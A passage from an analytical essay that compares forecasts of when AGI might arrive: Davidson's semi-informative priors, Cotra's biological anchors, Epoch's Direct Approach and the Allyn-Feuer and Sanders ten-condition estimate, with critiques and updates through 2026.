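He gave most weight to the ambitious technologies. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but they were all successes, and AGI may be harder than most of them. He therefore settled on a 25 percent chance in the first century of research, which corresponds to an N of 300. The conjectures have the best data but are probably the least relevant to AGI. The figure for transformative developments depends on assuming that history contains two of them.

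The four arguments don't determine N precisely, and Davidson described them all as fairly weak. Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which might imply a much lower probability. Across the values in the table, the forecast for 2036 ranges from 0.5 percent at 1/3,000 to 12 percent at 1/50. Davidson preferred a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives 1.5 to 9 percent by 2036.

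He may also have counted the failures twice. In the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, his summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he conceded that knowing AGI hadn't arrived might have influenced his choice of range. If it did, the failures had already increased N before the formula added them again as n, and his forecast is too low.

### More trials in each year

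A calendar year is an odd unit for measuring research, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. As an alternative, Davidson counted a trial each time the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI grew by 1 percent.

He used percentages because each extra researcher probably adds less than the one before. In a standard economic model of research, technology improves at the rate

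dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how much past progress helps or hinders new work. If φ is less than 1, as the history of research suggests, A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total research done so far. Each 1 percent added to R then improves technology by the same percentage. When φ is 0.5, for example, the improvement is always 2.01 percent. Davidson assumed that equal percentage improvements have equal chances of producing AGI. Had he counted each researcher-year as a trial instead, exponential growth would have squeezed most of the probability into about twenty years, which he thought far too confident.

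The number of trials in a year now depends on how fast research is growing. Davidson calibrated the new unit so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. Judging by its peer-reviewed papers, AI was growing at about 11 percent a year. The total grows by 1 percent about 4.2 times a year at the 4.3 percent rate and about 10.5 times at the 11 percent rate, so each year of AI research counts as roughly 2.5 typical years. The 64 years to 2020 become 159 typical years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40 typical years of new attempts. The formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8 percent, about twice the calendar-year answer.

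Faster growth adds failures as well as attempts. The attempts have more effect here because 159 failures are still few compared with an N of 300. But steady growth increases both in proportion, so the forecast can't exceed 16/(64 + 16), or 20 percent, however fast the growth is. It can be higher only if growth speeds up or the count starts later than 1956.

Davidson's third kind of trial was a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. He estimated that this computing power had grown by about 18 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since 1956, starting from one dollar's worth. Falling prices accounted for 11 of them and higher spending for the rest, with spending reaching about $4.6 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He expected prices to fall by two more orders of magnitude by 2036, and considered budgets of $100 million and $100 billion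 for the largest system. Computing power would grow faster than in the past under the bigger budget and slower under the smaller one. If five doublings of computing power count as one doubling of research, the forecasts are about 7 percent for the smaller budget and 12 percent for the bigger one. Davidson's central figure for this kind of trial was higher because he also used estimates of the computing power required, based on the brain and on evolution.

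| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 25% |

To combine these, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30 percent and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. He then shifted weight toward the assumptions that made the absence of AGI in 2020 least surprising. His central estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100. According to *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, his probability of AGI reaches 10 percent around 2044 and 50 percent only after 2100.

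Shifting weight between hypotheses can leave someone who was more hopeful about AGI in 1956 with a lower forecast in 2020. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave a 20 percent chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise trusted Laplace's rule. The rule made 64 failures so unlikely that by 2020 this person would be over 90 percent sure that AGI is impossible, and would give it less than a 2 percent chance of arriving by 2036. If they had started with a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead, the forecast would be 6.3 percent.

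### Counting from another date

The Dartmouth workshop is a natural place to start counting, but the choice is debatable. Davidson also tried 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as he thought the brain uses, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols. One could even argue that people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC.

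| Count starts | Forecast for 2036, N = 100 | Forecast for 2036, N = 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 12% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 5000 BC | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The last row gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 equaled only 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast with N at 300 was about 3 percent.

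A later start has little effect when N is 300, because the earlier failures had barely lowered the forecast. It matters more for someone who thought AGI fairly easy and also counts research growth. With N at 100 and research growing at 16 percent a year, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast from 15 to 25 percent. A later start is coherent for anyone who believes AGI was out of reach until computers were powerful enough, since failures on inadequate machines are weak evidence about the chance of success on adequate ones.

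### The evidence the prior leaves out

Some readers rejected the idea of repeated trials. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* pointed out that technology improves, which should make AGI more likely as time passes. Davidson's basic formula implies the opposite, that the annual chance was highest at the start. He tested a variant in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping the chance of AGI in the first century the same. This moves probability from early years to later ones, but the forecast for 2036 rises only to 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred.

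Another commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argued that a "first trial" is too poorly defined to have a sensible probability. That seems right, but the method doesn't really need that probability. Davidson could have started with the 25 percent chance of success in the first century and never mentioned the first year. His judgement about the century may be wrong, but people can at least compare it with the history of other technologies.

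A bigger problem in 2026 is that much better evidence is now available. Davidson wrote that a prior like this is of little use when people can measure progress toward a goal, or when success would have obvious precursors. In 2021 he thought the evidence he had excluded would mostly lower the near-term odds, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Ruling out AGI through 2025 cut his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent.

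The same kind of evidence now raises the odds. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. By November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought that TED-AI, which is close to Davidson's AGI, could well arrive before 2028. Meanwhile, six more years without success have lowered the calendar-year formula's annual chance slightly, from 1/364 to 1/370, even though progress in those years was rapid. Counting inputs helps somewhat because it accounts for the growth in spending. Davidson's smaller budget for 2036, $100 million, was out of date by 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. But even his $100 billion scenario gave only about a 12 percent chance.

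Direct evidence should therefore dominate a forecast for the next decade, though the prior still affects how confident anyone can be. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely that evidence is if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. Raising a prior of 4.6 percent to 50 percent requires a factor of about 21, while reaching 90 percent requires about 190 and reaching 99 percent about 2,000. Recent progress might well provide a factor of 21. A factor of 2,000 is much harder to defend because the signs of progress aren't independent. They come largely from the same methods, so most of the trends will stall if those methods do.

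The prior is also useful if present methods stall, since the abilities of current systems are then weaker evidence about the date of AGI. Ines, the hypothetical forecaster from the first section, gave HLMI a one-in-six chance by 2046 in that case. Davidson's formula with N at 300 gives about 5 percent for the same twenty years, or between 9 and 10 percent if research keeps growing at 11 percent a year. HLMI in the strict sense is harder than Davidson's AGI, so Ines would need a specific reason to go as high as one in six, such as expecting existing AI to help find the missing idea.

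## A forecast from computing power: what is required and what can be paid for

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the estimates of required computing power that raised Davidson's highest forecast. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she asked how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative model, and when somebody would be able to pay for them. On this view, feasibility depends on affordability, and researchers may already know roughly what to do and lack only a large enough computer.

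### Six guesses at the requirement

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. She chose six, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. She estimated the computing power required using the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | What training would resemble | Median requirement, in operations | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A human brain growing to adulthood | 10^28 | 5% |
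| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network learning from feedback over seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and feedback over years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback over months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
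| Evolution | All the animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Something costlier than evolution | More than 10^41 | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that a person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, for a total of 10^24 operations. That was only ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program from 2019. Cotra thought the estimate was much too low because AI systems need far more examples than people do. GPT-3's training text, for example, would take a person about 3,000 years to read. For this and similar reasons, she multiplied the estimate by 1,000. She then reduced the probability she gave to requirements so small that some company would probably have met them already, which raised the median to 10^28 operations.

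For the three neural-network anchors she used a formula:

training operations = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the equivalent of one second of human thought. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, with K and α estimated from existing systems. H is the horizon, or how long the model has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to run a company.

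Cotra's central values were 10^16 for F, ten times the figure for the brain, and 3 × 10^14 for P. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 examples. If each lasts a year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, training takes about 2 × 10^38 operations, close to her long-horizon median. (She gave every input a range, so a point calculation like this can miss her medians by a factor of ten or more.)

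The horizon was her biggest uncertainty, since going from one second to one year multiplies the computation needed for training by 30 million. She suspected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training it into a machine might require equally long trials. But shorter trials might be enough if people could reward individual steps without waiting for the outcome, or if a model could build long arguments out of short pieces of reasoning. Habits learned on short problems might also carry over to long ones. She therefore gave the medium horizon the most weight.

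She argued against the genome anchor by estimating the cost of training a network to pick up unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does. By her formula, this would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. If the genome were the right guide to the number of parameters, it would have cost less than $3 million. At that price somebody should have managed it, but several groups had tried to build systems that learn new skills quickly, with limited success.

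The evolution anchor multiplies the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by about 10^25 operations a second, the combined output of 10^21 creatures with nervous systems like a tiny worm's. Cotra regarded the result, about 10^41 operations, as close to an upper limit. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft with less computation than this estimate assigns to one second of evolution. She still gave a 10 percent probability to the requirement being higher than evolution's, said that 25 percent would be defensible, and assumed that in those cases transformative AI would not arrive this century.

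### What a budget buys in 2035

Three trends make such requirements easier to meet: hardware gets cheaper, companies spend more on their largest training run, and better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Multiplying the three gives an effective budget, measured by how many operations 2020 algorithms would need for the same result. The table projects one such budget to 2035. Its hardware and spending figures are from Cotra's 2020 forecast, and its 30 percent yearly gain from algorithms is about what she assumed.

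| | 2025 | Growth | 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | Doubles every 2 years | $32 billion |
| Operations per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 6.4 × 10^18 |
| Operations bought | 4 × 10^26 | | 2 × 10^29 |
| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | 3.7-fold | 30% a year | 51-fold |
| Effective budget | 1.5 × 10^27 | | 10^31 |

To get a probability from this, we need a distribution for the requirement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that its logarithm follows a bell curve with a median of 10^34 operations and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The 2035 budget is then one standard deviation below the median, and

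P(affordable by 2035) = Φ((31 − 34)/3) = Φ(−1) ≈ 16%

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Keeping back 10 percent for requirements beyond every anchor lowers the answer to 14 percent. A budget of 10^32 would give 25 percent before that deduction, and one of 10^34 would give 50.

Cotra's distribution gives the six anchors unequal weights, and its median is near that of the medium-horizon anchor. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra's best-guess inputs gave an 8 percent chance that the required computation would be affordable by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100.

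These dates are for when the computation becomes affordable, which is slightly different from when human-level machine intelligence becomes feasible. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar quotes Cotra's view that the model overstates the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when the data or testing may not be ready even if the computation is. Cotra also thought it understates the chance after several decades, because somebody may have found a different route by then. She expected the two errors to roughly cancel in between, and gave 2050 as her median.

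In August 2022 she moved the median to 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. The largest reason was that she had been imagining a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, and now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the rest would follow quickly. AI research also seemed easier to learn from short-horizon training, because code is plentiful and gives quick feedback. So she no longer thought the first transformative models would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people.

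She also corrected her figures for the price of computation, which had relied on an old chip, public rental rates and a low estimate of how much of a chip's capacity training can use. With all three fixed, a dollar buys nearly ten times as much computation. In the illustration above, that alone would raise the 2035 probability from 16 to about 25 percent.

### The Direct Approach and the tournament's inputs

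In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, a model that forecasts budgets the way Cotra does but without her biological comparisons. It estimates the training computation required from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as its training computation grows. The smaller the errors, the more text a judge must read to tell the model's writing from a person's. If each word gives an ideal judge 0.001 units of evidence, on a natural-log scale, then reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes ln(100)/0.001, or about 4,600 words. A language model that can keep up the imitation for the length of a scientific paper can presumably do the thinking that goes into one. The Direct Approach therefore uses the computation needed to train such a model as its estimate of the requirement.

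With Epoch's default inputs, the median date for transformative AI was 2036. Epoch presented this date as an extrapolation of past trends rather than as its staff's overall view.

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, had forecast some of the inputs to Epoch's model. Hadshar put these forecasts into the model and left the rest unchanged.

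| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly gain from algorithms, in orders of magnitude | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| The same gain as a multiple | 1.6 to 4.5 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
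| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

Spending growth made the most difference to the dates, closely followed by algorithms. The superforecasters' ranges are also narrow. Epoch's range for spending is more than ten times as wide as theirs, even though it is meant to cover only 80 percent of the possibilities and theirs is meant to cover 90 percent.

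Some of the gap comes from the questions themselves. The tournament asked about spending up to 2050, but growth of 91 percent a year can't last that long, because the cost of a $60 million training run would exceed the world's annual output in the 2040s. The algorithm question concerned an old image-recognition benchmark, on which progress might well slow down. The superforecasters also never endorsed the model. When the organisers asked them directly about transformative AI, they gave it a much lower probability than the model produces from their inputs.

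But the forecasting teams also misjudged the next two years. Their median forecasts imply that spending would double every 8.4 years, so the largest training run of 2050 would cost about $300 million. According to Altman, GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million by 2023. Teams argued that training costs had stayed around $10 million for years, that "easy money" was ending as Meta and Google cut back, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. Some suspected that companies had been spending to show off and would soon stop. Others expected spending to grow because rich companies were competing for a valuable product, and this turned out to be the better argument.

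Cotra's model gives a similar result when it uses the superforecasters' median answers. The chance that the computation is affordable by 2050 falls from 46 to about 20 percent, and the median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to between 2080 and 2090. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, though. They expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, while she had assumed 2 to 3.5 years.

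### What happened to the inputs by 2026

Effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, has grown faster than Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares Cotra's assumptions with figures that John Crox took from Epoch for a review of a related model by Davidson. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made each operation 3 times as effective every year. Effective compute therefore grew almost 11-fold a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold. Epoch's figures combine data for 2020 to 2025 with projections based on what companies plan to build, so the rate for 2026 is partly a forecast.

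Most of the error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed a gain of about 30 percent a year, and the actual gain was about 200 percent. That is 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, which is well inside Epoch's range and more than twice the top of the superforecasters' range. She had relied mainly on one paper, which found that matching a 2012 image-recognition system took 44 times less computation by 2019, or 1.7-fold progress a year. She assumed a slower rate than this because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad ability nobody can measure. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, because people have already made most of the available gains on easy ones. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on.

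If algorithms had improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025 and then returned to her 30 percent a year, the 2035 budget in the illustration would be 65 times as large, and the probability would be 35 percent instead of 16 percent. If they kept improving threefold a year until 2035, the probability would be 79 percent.

Cotra did much better on spending and hardware. AI companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, but growth rates allow a rough estimate. If operations per dollar rose by 32 percent a year, as she expected, then 3.6-fold annual growth in computation means that spending on the largest run grew about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from Epoch's $60 million for 2023, spending would reach about $1.2 billion in 2026. This estimate could be off by a factor of several, and the starting figure looks low next to Altman's remark about GPT-4, but the result is close to the $1 billion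 that Cotra forecast for 2025. By 2022 she had come to think that forecast was too high. The superforecasters' inputs would give around $40 million.

The same growth rate puts the largest training run of 2026 at a few times 10^26 operations, compared with about 10^23 for GPT-3 in 2020. Gains from algorithms raise the effective total to at least 10^29. This already exceeds the median of the lifetime anchor, which now looks even less likely than Cotra thought. If growth continued at this pace, effective compute would pass the short-horizon median around 2028 and the medium-horizon median around 2031. Crox got a similar date, 2030, when he put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model.

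Effective compute can't keep growing at its recent pace for long, because spending is limited. Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1 percent of the largest economy's output, which is about $300 billion for the United States today. If spending grows 2.7-fold a year, it would reach the cap around 2032. Effective compute would then grow perhaps fourfold a year, or possibly more slowly if algorithm research depends on ever larger experiments. So if the requirement is near the long-horizon or evolution anchors, the corrected inputs bring the date forward by less than the recent trend suggests.

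### Whether the anchors are relevant

Many readers never accepted the use of biology to estimate computing requirements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that knowing how much computation brains or evolution used is little help in estimating what an artificial system needs, since engineers don't work the way nature does. It would be hard, for instance, to predict an aeroplane's fuel use from a bird's diet.

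The usual reply is that the anchors only have to be roughly right. Astral Codex Ten reports that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the model's estimates, because the high and low anchors cancel out. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the odder anchors, but the medium-horizon anchor could still be wrong. A shared mistake, such as a poor estimate of how much computation the brain does, would also move several anchors together.

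Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, claimed less for the method. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the report useful for setting rough limits on the date. That seems the safest way to use it, because the medians in the table span thirteen orders of magnitude, and at the growth rate Cotra expected, each order of magnitude would take about two years.

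The progress of AI systems since 2020 gives some evidence about which anchor is closest. By early 2026, AI could complete many tasks that take a person an hour or more. Cotra's horizon is how long trainers wait for feedback, and she had listed the possibility that skills learned over short horizons would carry over to longer tasks. If that explains even part of the recent progress, the short-horizon anchor has become more plausible since 2020. The retrospective instead concludes that this anchor is too low, because AGI evidently needs more than the ability to do tasks lasting seconds, but this confuses the horizon with the length of task the finished system can do.

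### Whether computing power is enough

Yudkowsky also objected that AGI might need an idea nobody has had. He compared AGI to the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 and many people could in 1920. Most respondents to the AAAI poll had similar doubts about scaling up current approaches.

Cotra answered that existing methods had kept working as models grew, and that she knew of no strong reason for them to stop before the scale of the long-horizon anchor. She gave an 80 percent chance that a training run of about that size or smaller would succeed with 2020 algorithms, and said she could understand someone putting the chance closer to a third. Replacing 80 percent with a third would cut her probabilities by more than half in most years, so this judgement matters about as much as the rate of algorithmic progress.

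Progress since 2020 has favoured Cotra's view. Models have improved fairly steadily with effective compute, and the biggest change in method, letting models do more computation while they answer, built on the existing approach. This is good evidence that scaling could still bring gains in 2020, but weaker evidence that the remaining progress will come the same way. The gains also depended on new ideas. A threefold yearly gain from algorithms compounds to 243-fold in five years, and researchers had to find those improvements. Cotra's model requires a steady supply of modest ideas, and her critics doubted that modest ones would be enough.

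Despite his objection, Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did. If deep learning would take until the 2050s, he thought somebody would find a better method first. No new method has replaced deep learning, but his expectation of an earlier date now looks right, because deep learning itself improved faster than Cotra had forecast.

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, complained that the whole forecast depended on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation. If prices keep falling for long enough, even a requirement as huge as evolution's becomes affordable, and the anchors hardly matter. This criticism is fair for dates late in the century, but it matters less for the next decade, when budgets and algorithms contribute more than chip prices do. He also briefly noted how little support there was for the algorithm forecast.

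The report gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, had identified one cause: Cotra used single values for the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress where she should have used ranges. For example, someone might think algorithms are equally likely to improve by 30 or 200 percent a year. The lower rate gives a 16 percent chance by 2035 and the higher rate gives 79 percent, so the forecast should be the average, about 48 percent, rather than the result for the lower rate alone. Uncertainty about growth rates compounds over the years, and in this case most of it pointed toward earlier dates.

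## A forecast that multiplies ten necessary conditions

Cotra concentrated on one obstacle, the cost of training. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) instead lists ten necessary conditions, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get 0.4 percent. The paper was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Both authors took AI seriously. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on it at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics.

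The method uses a rule that holds for any set of events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Each probability after the first has to assume that the earlier conditions came true. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave these figures for 2043.

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
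| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
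| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five conditions are technical and have a joint probability of 1.1 percent. The other five concern avoiding derailment, meaning any event that delays success past 2043, and have a joint probability of 38 percent. The 70 percent chance of avoiding derailment by war therefore includes cases where a war causes only a short delay. The 95 percent figure for depressions is based on a 10 percent chance of a severe depression and roughly even odds that it would cause a derailment.

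### What counts as success

The contest defined AGI as AI that companies can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from AGI that is expensive or good at only some things. This definition is stricter than TAI. Sanders said they would have given a higher probability to AI that doubled the world's economic output, so even AI with that effect might not meet the contest's definition.

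Robots are on the list because much valuable work is physical. Sanders thought that existing robot bodies couldn't do most human jobs even if a human-level mind controlled them. He pointed out that plenty of people would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly any company hires them. If a human mind can't make today's robots worth using, a better artificial mind may not be enough either. One critic replied that the requirements for capable AI and capable robots trade off, since a very capable AI could get useful work out of a clumsy body.

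Strict HLMI also includes physical work at human cost, so its forecast makes a good comparison. HLMI doesn't require the chips condition, because a laboratory could run one artificial worker for $25 an hour without enough chips to run a billion. The AI Impacts survey also told respondents to ignore major disruptions. Without the chips and disruption conditions, the first four remain, with a joint probability of 2.3 percent by 2043. A few months after the paper appeared, the survey's respondents gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047. Most of this difference must come from the technical estimates, since the definitions are similar and the dates are only four years apart.

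The paper's forecast for the end of the century is much closer to the others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI a 41 percent chance by 2100, while the survey's FAOL group gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. Sanders guessed 3 percent for 2053. He thought progress would follow an S-curve and that 2043 might fall just before the steep part.

Many people who worry about AI care about systems weaker than the forecast requires. An AGI that costs $1,000 an hour and has no body could still be dangerous, or do valuable research. Dropping the cost and robot conditions, and leaving the other figures alone, raises the probability to 4.2 percent, and dropping the chips condition as well raises it to 9 percent. If the algorithms alone were enough, the probability would be 60 percent without counting derailments and 23 percent with them. The headline figure of less than 1 percent is therefore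 no reason to dismiss the chance of human-level software by 2043.

### Which conditions matter most

Running cost has by far the largest effect. If it were certain to fall below $25 an hour, the forecast probability would rise more than sixfold, to 2.5 percent. Removing all five derailments would raise the probability only to 1.1 percent.

The 16 percent comes from a very high estimate of how much computation the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. At the price she forecast for 2025, an hour of brain-equivalent computation would cost about $9 on her estimate and between $900,000 and $9 million on theirs. They allowed for early AGI needing anything from 10^16 to 10^25 operations a second, but on their central figures, hardware and software together still had to become about 100,000 times more efficient. Sanders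 said that lowering the brain estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16 percent. Even adding 20 points would raise the final probability to only 0.9 percent.

Fast learning has the next largest effect. People take years to learn a profession, and an AGI invented in 2038 would have only five years to learn every job. A program can play millions of games of Go in parallel because a computer can simulate the board and score the result. Driving is harder to simulate, so companies have to send out fleets of cars, collect data, retrain and send them out again. Sanders said he struggled to imagine an AI learning to teach swimming by practising on thousands of children at once. Critics answered that thousands of copies could share what they learn, and that once one system has a skill, a company can copy it to the rest. The point about copying seems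 strong, because people can't copy skills to each other, though the first system still has to learn the skill.

The next table raises the technical estimates one at a time and keeps each change for the following rows.

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.4% |
| Running cost from 16% to 50% | 1.2% |
| Fast learning from 40% to 80% | 2.5% |
| Algorithms from 60% to 90% | 3.7% |
| Chips and power from 46% to 80% | 6.5% |
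| Robots from 60% to 80% | 8.7% |

Three large increases in the technical figures raise the result about ninefold, but it is still below 4 percent. Ten equally likely conditions would each need a probability of 93 percent for their product to reach 50 percent.

But if the technical probabilities rise, the chances of avoiding derailment should rise too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that success before 2043 would probably come near the deadline, so a delay of a few years could easily prevent it. If the technology is easier than they thought, it would probably arrive earlier, and most wars and depressions would no longer delay it past 2043. If the chance of avoiding derailment were 70 percent instead of 38 percent, the 8.7 percent in the last row would become 16 percent.

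### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying a long list of conditions can make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall, but Trump won the nomination. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable at the time. Silver's more likely mistake was to give Trump no better than even odds at the last two stages even if he had passed the first four, because passing them would have shown that Silver had underestimated his appeal.

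Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes his complaint that people multiply absolute probabilities when they need conditional ones. He thought that even people who know to use conditional probabilities adjust their estimates too little when they only imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded.

A simple case shows how much correlation between conditions can matter. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of five technical conditions has a 90 percent chance of being met, and if it is hard, each has a 20 percent chance. Each condition alone then has a 55 percent chance, and multiplying the five together gives 5 percent. The correct probability of meeting all five is 0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.2^5, or about 30 percent. Each condition met makes it more likely that AGI is easy, so the probability of meeting the next one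 should rise, from 55 percent for the first to 77, 87, 89 and 90 percent for the rest.

People are also reluctant to give probabilities near 100 percent. If ten conditions each have a 95 percent chance and a cautious forecaster gives each 80 percent, the product falls from 60 to 11 percent. Each estimate looks only slightly low, but the error grows with the number of conditions.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these objections. They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small result, but said that each of their estimates already assumed success at the earlier steps. Their 46 percent for chips and power, for instance, was much higher than their estimate without that assumption, because a world close to AGI would build factories and power stations far faster. The assumption also made some conditions less likely, because they thought such a world would face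 more danger from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, though less from natural pandemics.

This reply answers the charge that they forgot to condition, but it doesn't show that they conditioned enough. Critics found places where they seem not to have. Much of the estimated risk from war came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If chip production had already grown massively, as the previous condition requires, Taiwan would probably matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that the risk estimate might be too high. Another critic doubted that a depression would do much to stop investment in a technology visibly close to doing most human work.

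### Other routes to the same result

Multiplying the conditions also gives too low a probability if some of them are optional. Algorithms and computing power, for example, can partly replace each other, since a company with very efficient algorithms needs fewer chips. Requiring success on both therefore excludes combinations that would work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reduced this problem by considering a wide range of computing needs, but they still treated massive growth in chips and power as necessary.

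AI systems that fall short of the definition might also help to meet the remaining conditions by designing better chips and robots. Sanders expected some acceleration, but thought the need for experiments and money would soon limit it. He argued that if AI did half the work of a 400-person laboratory, the staff could do the work of 800, which would be welcome but hardly revolutionary. He regarded the speed of this feedback effect as his main disagreement with his critics.

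One critic noticed that the paper includes five events that could disrupt progress but none that could restore it. He added three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5 percent chance raises the forecast from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable.

The 14 percent shouldn't replace the 0.4 percent, though. The critic himself allowed that worlds that are off course may miss the date by decades, in which case few would meet it even with a boom. At 1 percent each, the three events give a total of 3.3 percent. Listing many routes to success can inflate a forecast just as listing many obstacles deflates it, because people are as reluctant to say 0.1 percent as 99.9 percent. But the critic's calculation does show that a forecast below 1 percent is fragile,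 because even a small chance of being wrong about the whole list can easily be larger than the number the list produces.

### The conditions in 2025 and 2026

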